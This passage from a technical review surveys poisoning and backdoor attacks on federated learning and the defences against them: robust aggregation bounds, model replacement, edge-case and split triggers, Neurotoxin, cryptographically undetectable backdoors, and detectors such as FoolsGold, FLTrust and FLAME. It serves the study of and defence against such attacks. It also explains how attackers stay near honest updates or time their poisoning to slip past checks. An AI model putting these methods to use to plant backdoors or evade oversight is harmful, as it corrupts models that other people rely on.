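The limit applies to the clients in each round, which matters when rounds are small. If 20% of a large population is dishonest and the server samples five clients at random, about 6% of rounds will have a dishonest majority. About 26% will have at least two dishonest clients, more than the original Krum tolerates. In rounds of 50 clients, a dishonest majority will almost never occur.

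### When honest clients disagree

Most of the guarantees above become weak or fail when honest clients have different data. Suppose that the best value of a parameter is 0 for 90 of 100 hospitals and 1 for the other ten, which treat different patients. The best compromise is 0.1 if everyone is honest and 0 if the ten are dishonest. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so any value it chooses is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them. More rounds don't help, because they only bring more of the same updates. If the best value for the ten hospitals is 100 instead of 1, the unavoidable error grows to 5.

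Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proved a general version of this. Let $\zeta^2$ be the average squared difference between one honest client's gradient and the honest average. For any algorithm, there are cases in which training ends at a point where the squared gradient is still at least proportional to

$$\delta\zeta^2$$

At the best model the gradient would be zero. More computation cannot remove this error, because the server lacks the information needed. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a newer bound using two honest clients whose losses have different shapes. The aggregation rule in that proof satisfies a standard definition of robustness but still leads training to the minimum of the wrong function.

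Disagreement also lowers the breakdown point. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes how strongly honest gradients differ, relative to the size of their average, by a number $B$. The tolerable share of dishonest clients is then at most

$$\frac{1}{B^2+2}$$

This is the familiar one half when $B = 0$, one third when $B = 1$, and 9% when $B = 3$.

Rules that protect against dishonest clients can make a model worse even when every client is honest. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a simple example. A rule that guarantees protection against ten dishonest clients out of 100 must return 0 when 90 send 0 and ten send 1, since the ten could all be attackers. If they are honest, the model ignores them. Karimireddy and colleagues found the same effect in training on heterogeneous data. When some handwritten digits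 were much rarer than others, a model trained with the coordinate-wise median learned little beyond the most common digits, although no client was dishonest. An attacker can make the imbalance worse by copying an honest client, and no filter can tell the copy from the original.

Their remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the robust rule to the group averages. Groups of two halve the variance between the rule's inputs, but one dishonest client corrupts its whole group. If five of 20 clients are attackers, they can corrupt up to five of the ten groups. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that, in the worst case, this lowers a breakdown point from 0.5 to 0.25.

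Karimireddy and colleagues also found a way around their own lower bound. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data at once, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero as training proceeds, so an attacker who keeps sending large updates stands out more and more. The hospitals in the example could not benefit, because no single value suits both groups. A larger model might help if it could distinguish the two kinds of patient. However, the spare capacity that lets a model fit every client's data can also let it learn a backdoor.

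These theorems concern the model's overall loss, which a backdoor hardly changes, so a training run can meet every guarantee so far and still produce a model with a backdoor. In the simple logistic model of a trigger, the coordinate-wise median would stop the attack. Honest updates don't change the trigger's weight, so the median of that weight's updates is 0 and the weight never grows. But the median would also keep the weight of a useful word from growing if only a tenth of clients ever typed it. In a deep network, honest updates change nearly every parameter by varying amounts, and an attacker can hide malicious changes among them.

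### Small pushes in the same direction

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) argues that harmful updates need not look unusual, because honest updates vary at random and an attacker can stay within that variation.

In the toy set, suppose E sends (2, 2). This is 1.4 from the honest average, closer than any honest update, so a test that rejected it for its distance would also have to reject every honest update. Krum would even choose it, with a score of 3 against 6 for A. One such update does little harm, but E can push in the same direction every round, while the honest clients' deviations vary and largely cancel. Baruch and colleagues reported that corrupting 20% of participants could cut an image classifier's accuracy by 50%, or plant a backdoor without hurting its accuracy, despite the defences of the time.

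In "Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization", Karimireddy and colleagues proved that every rule that uses only the current round's updates, including Krum, both medians and the trimmed mean, has this weakness. On some problems, the error stays at least proportional to $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ however long training runs, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of each honest client's updates and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum.

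Tracking each client over time can reveal small shifts that a single round hides. Suppose an honest client's update to some parameter varies with a standard deviation of 1, and a dishonest client shifts its own by −0.5 every round. In one round, the noise hides the shift. Over 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the honest client's average falls to 0.1, so a shift of −0.5 is five standard deviations from the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training converges when each client sends a running average of its gradients, known as momentum, and the server combines these averages using any rule that meets their definition of robustness.

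The proof assumes that all clients have the same kind of data and that the same clients are dishonest throughout. If the attacker can use different clients each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm. Momentum is therefore better suited to training across five hospitals than across millions of phones that each take part once or twice. It also does not help with differences between clients' data, because a phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect deviates in the same direction every round, just as an attacker would.

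### Certificates for individual predictions

Certified defences guarantee that an attack below a certain size, called the certified radius, does not change the model's answer to a particular input. This is more directly useful than a guarantee that the error in the parameters is small. Different defences measure the radius in different units.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measures the certified radius in clients, as the number that can be dishonest without changing the prediction. The server divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model with each group, and takes a vote among the models. If the groups don't overlap, each dishonest client can corrupt only one model and so switch at most one vote. For example, suppose 1,000 clients form 50 groups of 20, and 40 models label a photograph "stop sign" while ten label it "speed limit". Fourteen dishonest clients could narrow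 the vote to 26 against 24, but a fifteenth could force a tie, so the certified radius is 14 clients.

This guarantee holds for any attack and any mixture of client data, because the proof depends only on the vote counts. But even a unanimous vote among 50 models guarantees protection against only 24 malicious clients, or 2.4% of the total. Dividing the clients into more groups would raise that limit, but each model would learn from fewer clients and make more mistakes. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) tested an earlier version, with randomly sampled groups, on handwritten digits. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, they reported a certified accuracy of 88%, meaning that for 88% of test images the answer was correct and provably unaffected by the malicious clients. Training 50 digit classifiers is cheap, but few organisations could afford to train 50 large language models.

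*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) keeps a single model. After each round, the server clips the model's parameters to a maximum length $\rho$ and adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each one. After training, many noisy copies of the final model vote on each input. The radius here is the amount by which the attacker may alter its training examples, such as the strength of a trigger. It shrinks when there are more attackers, when they poison a larger share of their data, or when they scale up their updates more.

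The proof covers attackers who strike together in one round, with clean training afterwards. Clipping keeps the attacked model and its clean counterpart within $2\rho$ of each other, and noise then blurs the difference. Each clean round multiplies the remaining statistical difference by at most

$$2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\rho$ is twice $\sigma$, the factor is 0.954, and 100 clean rounds reduce the difference to under 1% of its original size. If $\rho$ is five times $\sigma$, the factor is 0.9999994 and the later rounds contribute almost nothing to the guarantee. Strong noise therefore buys a larger radius at the expense of accuracy, since it blurs what honest clients taught the model too. Xie and colleagues demonstrated the method on logistic regression, which is much simpler than a deep network.

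### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Both certificates assume an honest server. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier who trains the whole model can add a backdoor that nobody can find in a reasonable time by querying the model.

The construction relies on digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message but let only the holder of a secret key sign it. The altered model answers differently from the clean model only when the input contains a valid signature. Finding even one such input without the key would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible, so no set of test questions would reveal the change.

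An inspector who can read all the parameters might notice the signature check. But for some simpler models with a layer of randomly chosen features, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a supplier can hide a backdoor even from an inspector with full access to the parameters and the training data. The supplier secretly chooses the features in a way that looks random. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard. It does not cover large networks in which training adjusts every layer, and a federated client has far less control than this supplier. An auditor who could check the training process, including where its random numbers came from, might still catch the supplier.

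In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) made a broader argument about models that learn from the public. High accuracy seems to require memorising large amounts of data, and the data come from very different users, some of them fake. Lower bounds like the one for the hospitals then imply that such a model cannot be both highly accurate and highly secure. The argument rests on theorems about simpler problems, and its force depends on whether one model can satisfy all honest users at once. A model could plausibly do so on the spelling of a word, but much less plausibly on questions where people disagree.

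### Waiting for a backdoor to wash out

Later honest training might remove a backdoor even if nobody detects it. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) models this as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one. An owner hands a model to one outside trainer at a time. The trainer is malicious with probability $p$, in which case it pushes the backdoor forward, and honest with probability $q = 1-p$. The backdoor starts working after $\tau$ malicious steps. It then survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row ($\pi$ is a count, not the circle constant) and fails on the next.

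The waiting time depends heavily on what an honest step does to a half-built backdoor. Suppose that 10% of the chosen trainers are malicious and the attack needs three malicious steps. If honest steps leave the attacker's progress intact, each malicious step takes ten steps to arrive on average, and the expected wait is

$$\frac{\tau}{p} = \frac{3}{0.1} = 30$$

If every honest step resets progress to zero, the attacker needs three malicious steps in a row, and the expected wait is

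$$\frac{1-p^\tau}{q\,p^\tau} = \frac{1-0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001} = 1{,}110$$

If the finished backdoor survives five honest steps, the formulas imply that in the long run it works 47% of the time when progress is kept and 0.9% of the time when progress resets.

Real training falls between these extremes. For a small image classifier, Seddik and colleagues estimated that a backdoor took two malicious steps to plant and survived 27 honest ones. With those values and 10% malicious trainers, the same formulas imply that the backdoor would work between 64% and 95% of the time. Honest training alone is therefore a poor defence whenever a backdoor takes fewer steps to plant than to remove.

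They therefore added verification, in which the owner rechecks a random 10% of steps, catches 90% of the malicious ones it checks, and reduces a caught trainer's chance of being selected by 20%. They proved that the attacker's chance of success eventually goes to zero. In an experiment where half of 100 trainers were malicious, the attack success rate was 99.52% without verification and 7.20% with it. Clean accuracy stayed at 80%, and verification added less than 3% to the running time.

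A drop that large is hard to reconcile with the stated settings. Over 10,000 steps, these checks would catch at most about 450 malicious steps on average, or nine per malicious trainer. Nine reductions of 20% leave a trainer with 13% of its original weight, so malicious trainers would still perform more than a tenth of the steps at the end. Under the model's formulas, the backdoor would work most of the time at that rate. The published formula penalizes only the trainer who is caught, whereas penalizing all malicious trainers at once would explain the result.

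The defence also depends on the attacker not knowing when training will end. An attacker who knew could keep its full chance of selection by behaving honestly until the last few dozen steps, then start poisoning. Each poisoned step has a 9% chance of detection, so three would all go undetected about 75% of the time, and later penalties would come too late. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that a last-minute attack would bypass the washing-out, and argue that the owner can keep the schedule private. But they also assume the attacker has full access to the training recipe, which often includes a schedule for lowering the learning rate that would show roughly how much training remains. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact end either, since a backdoor that survives 27 honest steps can be planted up to 27 steps before it. In continual training, the attacker could time the poisoning to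 any release of an updated model.

Verification of this kind requires the owner to have the trainer's data and repeat the work. A federated server does not have the data, and under secure aggregation it does not have the individual updates either. Further training does not necessarily remove a backdoor, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a supplier can construct a network whose behaviour does not change under further gradient training.

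## Attack experiments on federated image and text models

In the simplest attack on a federated model, a client mislabels its own data, trains as instructed and sends back the result, which requires no special software. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) measured how much damage this does. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and divided its 50,000 training pictures evenly among 50 clients. The server sampled five clients in each of 200 rounds, and the malicious clients relabelled all their dogs as cats. Without an attack, the model recognised 69% of the dogs in the test set.

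| Malicious clients | Compromised share | Drop in the share of dogs recognised (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | 2% | 0 |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 3.2 |
| 5 of 50 | 10% | 7.9 |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 25.4 |
| 15 of 50 | 30% | 49.5 |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 69.2 |

With 20 malicious clients, the model recognised no dogs at all, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, and misclassifying those it had previously recognised should have lowered accuracy by 6.9 points. Part of this drop was offset because a model trained to label dogs as cats also labels more real cats correctly. With five malicious clients, the share of cats it recognised rose by three points.

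When the malicious clients stopped after round 75, the model recovered and ended up about as good as an unpoisoned one, although a few runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. When they joined only after round 75, the finished model recognised 57.5% of dogs if the final round included a malicious client and 73.1% if it didn't. With five malicious clients among 50, about 42% of rounds include at least one. The other 45 clients hold about 4,500 correctly labelled dog images, so rounds without a malicious client help undo the poisoning. Honest clients do much less to undo a backdoor, because they rarely have examples that contradict it.

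### One client that rewrites its update

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that a malicious client can do far more by tampering with its model update than by only poisoning its training data. They trained a next-word predictor on Reddit posts with 80,000 participants, and the backdoor made it finish certain sentences with a word the attacker chose. An attacker who only poisoned data needed 400 malicious participants, or 0.5%, to reach an attack success rate of 50%. An attacker who used model replacement, which enlarges the malicious update so that it survives averaging, needed eight, or 0.01%.

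Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. A single malicious client, selected for a single round, could raise the attack success rate to 100% without making the model less accurate on its main task. They count an attack as successful if the backdoor works well for even one round, a lenient standard, but they report that it usually lasted for many. An attacker who controlled fewer than 1% of the participants could keep the model from unlearning the backdoor.

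*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* tested an attacker who controlled one client out of ten, or one out of 100 with ten sampled each round. In the main example, the attacker wanted a clothing classifier to label one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. With ten clients, the model did so with high confidence after three rounds and still performed well on other pictures. The attack was targeted poisoning rather than a backdoor because it used no trigger.

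A server could have caught the basic version of this attack because the malicious update lowered accuracy when tested alone and its distances from other updates were unusual. When the attacker penalised both signs during its own training, its updates escaped detection in almost all rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used the same principle against other detectors. They also argued that the rival attack's aggressive training makes the model forget quickly, so the attacker has to take part in every round.

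*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* reports that mislabelled data from a single malicious client had little effect. This is consistent with the results on dogs and cats, where one malicious client among 50 had no effect. Label flipping works when many clients do it, but a single client can succeed by manipulating its update.

### Clipping, noise and rare inputs

Norm clipping should weaken model replacement, which depends on very large updates. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues examined this defence in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019), using handwritten characters grouped by writer. They allowed honest clients to hold correctly labelled examples of the targeted inputs. The attacks' success depended heavily on the share of clients that were compromised. Clipping the updates and adding a little random noise to the result defended against the attacks without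 reducing overall accuracy.

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues responded in 2020 with *Attack of the Tails*. Their edge-case backdoors target inputs so rare that honest clients hold almost none of them. For example, a vehicle classifier may see thousands of buses in training but hardly any painted like one small town's fleet. If an attacker trains the model to label those buses as lorries, honest clients have very few correctly labelled examples to counteract it. The paper disagrees with Sun and colleagues partly because they studied a different target, one that their honest clients did have examples of. Edge-case backdoors affect few inputs, but *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) points out that they harm inputs that are already underrepresented and could be dangerous in self-driving cars.

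*Attack of the Tails* also includes theorems. One links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but which the model gets wrong. Suppose that a network's first layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, and that adding a small change $\delta$ to a rare input $x$ produces the answer the attacker wants. The attacker would like the same answer for $x$ itself, without altering it. Let $u$ be the part of $x$ that no combination of ordinary training inputs can reproduce. The attacker changes the matrix by

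$$\Delta W = \frac{W\delta\,u^{\top}}{\lVert u\rVert^2}$$

Then $(W+\Delta W)x = W(x+\delta)$, so the later layers receive what the altered input would have produced. $\Delta W$ has no effect on any ordinary training input, because $u$ is perpendicular to all of them. The size of $\Delta W$ is $\lVert W\delta\rVert / \lVert u\rVert$. If $\lVert W\delta\rVert$ is 0.5, an unusual input with $\lVert u\rVert = 10$ requires a change of only 0.05, while a more ordinary one with $\lVert u\rVert = 0.1$ requires a change of 5.

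Where this construction applies, a network can be safe from such backdoors only if it is also safe from adversarial examples, and nobody knows how to guarantee that in general. But the construction needs a direction in which ordinary data have no component. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so the first layer may have no such direction. The theorem fits models with unused directions much better.

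A second result is that deciding whether a network contains a backdoor is NP-hard, so no known algorithm could do it for every network in a reasonable time. The triggering inputs can also occupy so little of the input space that a gradient-guided search would almost certainly miss them. These results describe the worst case, and backdoors planted in practice may be much easier to find.

Clipping with noise has since had mixed results even against ordinary triggers. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, tested it against small patches added to pictures, with 100 clients, four of them malicious, and ten clients sampled per round. On handwritten digits it cut the attack success rate from 92% to 0.4%. On clothing pictures the rate fell only from 94% to 66%, and on CIFAR-10 from 87% to 71%. Stronger noise would probably have lowered these rates further, but on CIFAR-10 they limited it to a level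 that reduced clean accuracy by less than one point. The defence still works best on handwriting, which is the kind of data Sun and colleagues used.

### How quickly a backdoor fades

Lian and colleagues also tracked their backdoors for 100 rounds of clean training after the attack. The four malicious clients sent about 80 updates in total, either spread over 200 rounds by random sampling or sent in 20 consecutive rounds. The table gives attack success rates at the end of the attack and after the clean rounds, averaged over five runs.

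| Data and network | Spread over 200 rounds | Packed into 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional network | 92% → 67% | 96% → 30% |
| Clothing, small convolutional network | 94% → 79% | 99% → 44% |
| Clothing, fully connected network | 98% → 96% | 100% → 85% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87% → 53% | 92% → 32% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 81% → 61% | 88% → 35% |

The concentrated attack looked slightly stronger at first but faded much faster, possibly because a spread-out attack is interrupted by many clean rounds and only the changes that survive them accumulate. Fading also depended on the network, and there was very little of it in the fully connected one. An experiment that ended when the poisoning stopped would not have shown these differences in fading, and 12 of the 19 studies that Lian and colleagues reviewed reported no clean period after the poisoning.

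Clean training erases a backdoor by changing the parameters that carry it, but it changes some parameters far more than others. Neurotoxin, an attack that Zhang, Panda and colleagues published in 2022, exploits this difference. The attacker estimates which parameters honest clients change most and changes only the rest. Suppose that each round of clean training undoes 10% of a malicious change in the first group of parameters and 0.1% in the second. After 50 rounds, a backdoor entirely in the first group would keep 0.5% of its strength, while one split evenly between the two groups would keep 48%.

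Zhang, Panda and colleagues reported that this could double how long backdoors lasted. Lian and colleagues tried an adapted version with one attacker. After 100 clean rounds, its average success rate was 0.1 to 4.8 points lower than an ordinary attack's, depending on the data and network. They caution that their version may be weaker than the carefully tuned original because it estimated honest clients' changes from the previous round's overall update instead of from clean data. The result suggests that the method is sensitive to how well the attacker can predict what honest clients will do.

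### Does splitting a trigger help?

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed splitting a backdoor trigger among several clients. Each of four malicious clients trains on pictures with one of the trigger's four small bars, and the attacker later uses all four bars together. The paper reported that this was more effective, longer lasting and harder to detect than having one client train with the whole trigger. Many later attacks built on the idea, and *DBA* became a standard test for defences.

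The split attack also had four times as many attackers, so the comparison changed two things at once. Lian and colleagues found that none of the 19 studies they examined compared a split trigger with a complete one delivered by the same clients. They therefore set up three groups of runs, with one attacker using the whole trigger, four attackers using the whole trigger, and four attackers using one piece each. Within each comparison, the runs used the same clients, data and sampling order. Including tests of defences and other layouts, there were 875 runs in total.

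In all 30 settings where Lian and colleagues measured the effect of adding attackers, the attack success rate rose in every run, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when the split and complete triggers had the same opportunity for tuning. Before that tuning, splitting appeared to lower the rate by up to 56 points on small networks, because the amount of local training had been chosen to suit the complete trigger. This was the same kind of unfair comparison, but biased against splitting, and Lian and colleagues reported it themselves.

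They also reproduced the setting in which attackers take turns and each acts once. After 100 clean rounds, the split trigger was 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who acted once, much as Xie and colleagues had claimed. But four attackers with the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of the one-time attacker, and a single attacker who acted four times came within 6.1 points of those four. The split trigger's original advantage therefore came mostly from the number of malicious updates.

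Whether splitting the trigger helped depended on the layout of its pieces. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split trigger ended 9.6 points behind the complete one when the bars were close together, as in *DBA*, but 16.6 points ahead when the same bars were in the four corners of the picture. Moving the bars hardly affected the complete trigger, and the corner layout also favoured splitting on another network, on greyscale pictures and on traffic signs. It is unclear whether the distance between the pieces or their position in the picture causes this. Each setting had only five runs, so even a difference in the same direction in all five could arise by chance about 6% of the time.

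### What the pieces do by themselves

In these experiments, no model trained on separate pieces of a trigger needed all of them to activate the backdoor. In these split-trigger models, the best single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. In 19 of the 60 split-trigger models, one piece alone worked at least 80% of the time.

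The logistic model of a trigger shows how this can happen. Suppose ordinary features give a score of −4 and each of the trigger's four pieces has its own weight. If every poisoned example contains all four pieces, their weights grow together, and 1.5 each is enough to bring the score to 2, a probability of 88%. One piece alone then gives a score of −2.5, or 8%. If each poisoned example contains only one piece, that piece's weight must reach 6 to produce the same 88%, so the attacker ends up with four separate triggers.

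Defenders could therefore remove the complete trigger and leave a working piece behind. Lian and colleagues checked 15 papers that had used *DBA* to evaluate an attack or a defence, and none had tested single pieces of the trigger. They ran the test themselves with three repair methods, each using 100 clean pictures. Fine-tuning the model on the clean pictures lowered clean accuracy by about five points and left the backdoors intact, as did fine-pruning, which first removes inactive parts of the network. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it, worked better but lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 to 9.6 points. Its effect on attack success rates was as follows.

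| Network and layout | Complete trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, pieces close together | 87% → 21% | 86% → 12% |
| VGG-11, pieces close together | 81% → 28% | 75% → 19% |
| ResNet-18, pieces in the corners | 86% → 35% | 93% → 58% |

No model showed the feared result, in which a piece of the trigger still worked at least half the time after the whole trigger's success rate had fallen below 20%. The corner layout again differed from the others, because its split backdoor still worked more than half the time after the repair. A defender who tested only the usual compact layout would have concluded that split triggers were easier to remove.

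### Triggers that look natural

Most of these experiments use patches that seldom occur in real pictures. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) instead used image-editing software to add plausible objects. In one task, a model classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and sunglasses were the trigger for the answer "black". Eight clients, two of them malicious, held 1,000 pictures each and took part in every round.

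They compared an ordinary backdoor attack with one that also trained the malicious clients to keep their updates close to the current model. The results for ResNet-18 under five aggregation rules and filters were:

| Server's method | Success, ordinary attack | Success, adapted attack | Clean accuracy, adapted attack | Clean accuracy, honest clients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 77% | 81% | 85% | 86% |
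| Trimmed mean | 80% | 87% | 85% | 86% |
| Multi-Krum | 52% | 85% | 80% | 88% |
| FLAME | 59% | 60% | 84% | 86% |
| FilterFL | 62% | 88% | 83% | 86% |

The adapted attack made the largest difference under Multi-Krum, which averages several updates that lie close to their neighbours, and under FilterFL, which looks for backdoor components in the updates. Under Multi-Krum it also lowered clean accuracy by eight points, which a server with its own test data might detect. In a second task, a small object above a stop sign caused the model to classify the sign as a different one. The adapted attack succeeded at least 98% of the time under four of the methods and 90% under FilterFL. Even with only honest clients, FilterFL reached a clean accuracy of 79% on this task, compared with 97% for plain averaging.

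Herath and colleagues conclude that tests with artificial patches underestimate the threat. Their results show that natural-looking triggers can work, but both attacks in the table used such triggers, so the comparison measures the benefit of the adapted training. A direct test would compare sunglasses with a patch under the same conditions. Their tables also lack an attack success rate for an unpoisoned model, which would sometimes answer "black" by mistake. Because the sunglasses were added with editing software, the experiment does not show how well real ones would work in front of a camera.

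### Small models and crowded rounds

An attacker who joins every round has a much easier task than one who must wait to be sampled. If a server samples ten of 100 clients at random, and four of the 100 are malicious, it selects all four together only about once in 18,700 rounds. In the *DBA* image experiments with repeated poisoning, all four took part in every poisoned round and supplied 40% of the updates. The two malicious clients in the sunglasses experiment supplied 25% of the updates in every round. Of the 15 papers that Lian and colleagues checked, eight did not report whether the attackers were sampled or forced into rounds.

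Most of these experiments also had far fewer clients than a system of phones would. The Reddit experiment, with its 80,000 participants, comes closest, and it also has by far the smallest compromised share. In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* and the experiments by Tolpegin and colleagues, all clients had similar data, which is rare among real users.

Most of the networks in these experiments classify small images into at most a few dozen classes. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Extra capacity might help a backdoor last, but large models are usually pretrained extensively and then change only slightly, which could make a new behaviour easier or harder to implant. The attacker's goal also differs. A backdoor has to make a classifier give one wrong label, or the Reddit predictor suggest one wrong word,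 whereas a backdoor in a chatbot may have to change a whole answer.

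## Detection experiments that inspect client updates

A malicious update may differ from honest ones in its direction, its length, the signs of its entries or its consistency over time. Detectors measure one or more of these, then reject suspicious updates or give them less weight. They need to see each client's update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

A detector's recall is the share of malicious updates that it rejects, its precision is the share of rejected updates that are malicious, and its false-alarm rate is the share of honest updates that it rejects. Recall means little by itself, because a detector that rejects every update has a recall of 100%.

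Researchers who propose a detector choose the conditions in which they test it, so most of the figures below come from two later comparisons. Dao and colleagues implemented 14 attacks and 17 defences, and tested a selection of them on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on handwritten characters with 3,550 clients, one per writer. The attacker controlled 10% of clients. The server sampled clients at random, ten per round for CIFAR-10 and 30 for handwriting. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of clean training. In *On the Out-of-Distribution Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning*, Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025) mostly used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 took part in every round.

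Rejecting updates at random gives a baseline for judging a detector's precision. If clients are sampled at random, about a third of rounds in the CIFAR-10 tests would include no malicious client. In the remaining rounds, an average of 15% of updates would be malicious, so random rejection would have a precision of about 15%. In the handwriting tests, its precision would be about 10%.

### Colluding clients that resemble each other

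An attacker who can register one fake client can often register many. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, call such clients sybils and argue that they send unusually similar updates because they share a goal. Their method, FoolsGold, adds up each client's updates over time and compares the totals for every pair of clients using cosine similarity. This is 1 when two totals point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions, and it does not depend on their lengths.

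Each client's weight depends on its highest similarity to any other client. With the standard setting, a client gets zero weight if that similarity is above about 0.62 and full weight if it is below about 0.38, provided that at least one client has no similarity to any other. Fung and colleagues add a step they call pardoning, which is meant to protect honest clients that happen to resemble a sybil.

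In Fung and colleagues' main example, ten honest clients each held images of a different handwritten digit, and sybils relabelled 1s as 7s. Without a defence, two sybils made the model read 96% of 1s as 7s. FoolsGold prevented the attack even with 990 sybils, whereas Multi-Krum failed once sybils made up more than a third of the clients. The honest clients' data did not overlap in this example, which makes sybils easy to spot. But when Fung and colleagues varied the overlap, an attack by five sybils against FoolsGold still never succeeded more than 1% of the time.

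FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there was no accomplice whose updates resembled the attacker's. It also penalised an honest client on network-intrusion data by mistaking it for the attacker's accomplice. Under the random sampling that Dao and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, about 41% of rounds would include exactly one malicious client. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a method that catches small numbers of attackers.

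The evidence on false alarms conflicts. When Dao and colleagues trained a model from scratch with no attacker present, it reached 10.2% accuracy with FoolsGold and 74.8% with plain averaging. Xu and colleagues made the same comparison on CIFAR-10 and found almost no loss, with 91.7% for FoolsGold and 91.9% for plain averaging. FoolsGold could reduce the weight of honest clients with similar data, as it does with sybils, but that would not explain the second result. Differences in implementation may affect accuracy as much as the method does.

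The number of comparisons also grows with the square of the number of clients, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. A thousand clients form about 500,000 pairs, and the server has to store a history for each client.

### Agreement with a trusted update

A server with some clean data can compute an update that it knows is not poisoned. In *FLTrust*, Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) propose that the server keep about 100 clean examples. In each round the server trains on these examples and gives every client a trust score, which is the cosine similarity between the client's update and the server's, with negative values set to zero. The server then rescales the clients' updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust score.

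The five updates used earlier to compare aggregation rules show how this works. The honest clients sent (1, 2), (2, 5), (3, 1) and (6, 4), and the attacker sent (18, −17). Suppose the server's own update is (3, 3), which is also the honest average. The honest clients then score between 0.89 and 0.98, and the attacker scores 0.03. The aggregated update is (2.8, 2.8), which is closer to the honest average than the result of any of the robust rules. But if the server's examples are unrepresentative and its update is (5, −1), the attacker's score rises to 0.85, and two of the honest clients' scores fall to 0.26 and 0.18.

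Cao and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 in which 20 of 100 clients enlarged their updates. The attack succeeded 100% of the time under plain averaging, 96% under both the trimmed mean and the median, and 2% under FLTrust. Krum reduced the success rate to 7%, but the resulting model misclassified 44% of ordinary images, compared with 18% for FLTrust.

They also tested an adaptive attack designed to raise the model's error. The next table shows the attack's effect on CIFAR-10 as the server's 100 examples became less representative. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a representative set has 10% of its examples in each class.

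| Share of the server's examples from one class | Error without an attack | Error under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 40% | 18% | 27% |
| 60% | 21% | 68% |
| 80% | 90% | 90% |

On CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error of 90%, the defence withstood the adaptive attack even when 60% of clients were malicious, provided its examples were representative. No rule that relies only on the clients' updates could guarantee this. Cao and colleagues also proved a bound on the model's error for any number of malicious clients, assuming that the loss has a single well-defined minimum and that the server and all clients have the same kind of data.

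The backdoor attack in these tests was not tailored to FLTrust, and the adaptive attack did not plant a backdoor. The results therefore don't show how well FLTrust would withstand a backdoor attack designed to evade it.

Dao and colleagues object that a server with clean data contradicts the privacy guarantees of federated training. Cao and colleagues partly answer this by noting that Google asked employees to type on its keyboard to create such a dataset. Employees who agree to this don't give up anyone else's privacy. But they may not write like the company's users, which is a harder problem. The table shows how much this difference could matter.

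### Clusters of updates

Some early detectors sorted updates into two groups and discarded the smaller one. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) points out two problems with this. If nobody is attacking, the smaller group contains only honest updates. And if an attacker plants several backdoors at once, some malicious updates may end up in the same group as the honest ones.

FLAME instead looks for a single dense cluster that contains more than half of the clients, and rejects every update outside it. It compares clients by cosine distance, which is one minus cosine similarity. The server then clips the remaining updates to the median length, averages them and adds random noise. Nguyen and colleagues accept that some malicious updates will pass the filter, and rely on clipping and noise to remove any remaining backdoor. They prove that enough noise removes the backdoor in linear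 models, but for deep networks their evidence is experimental.

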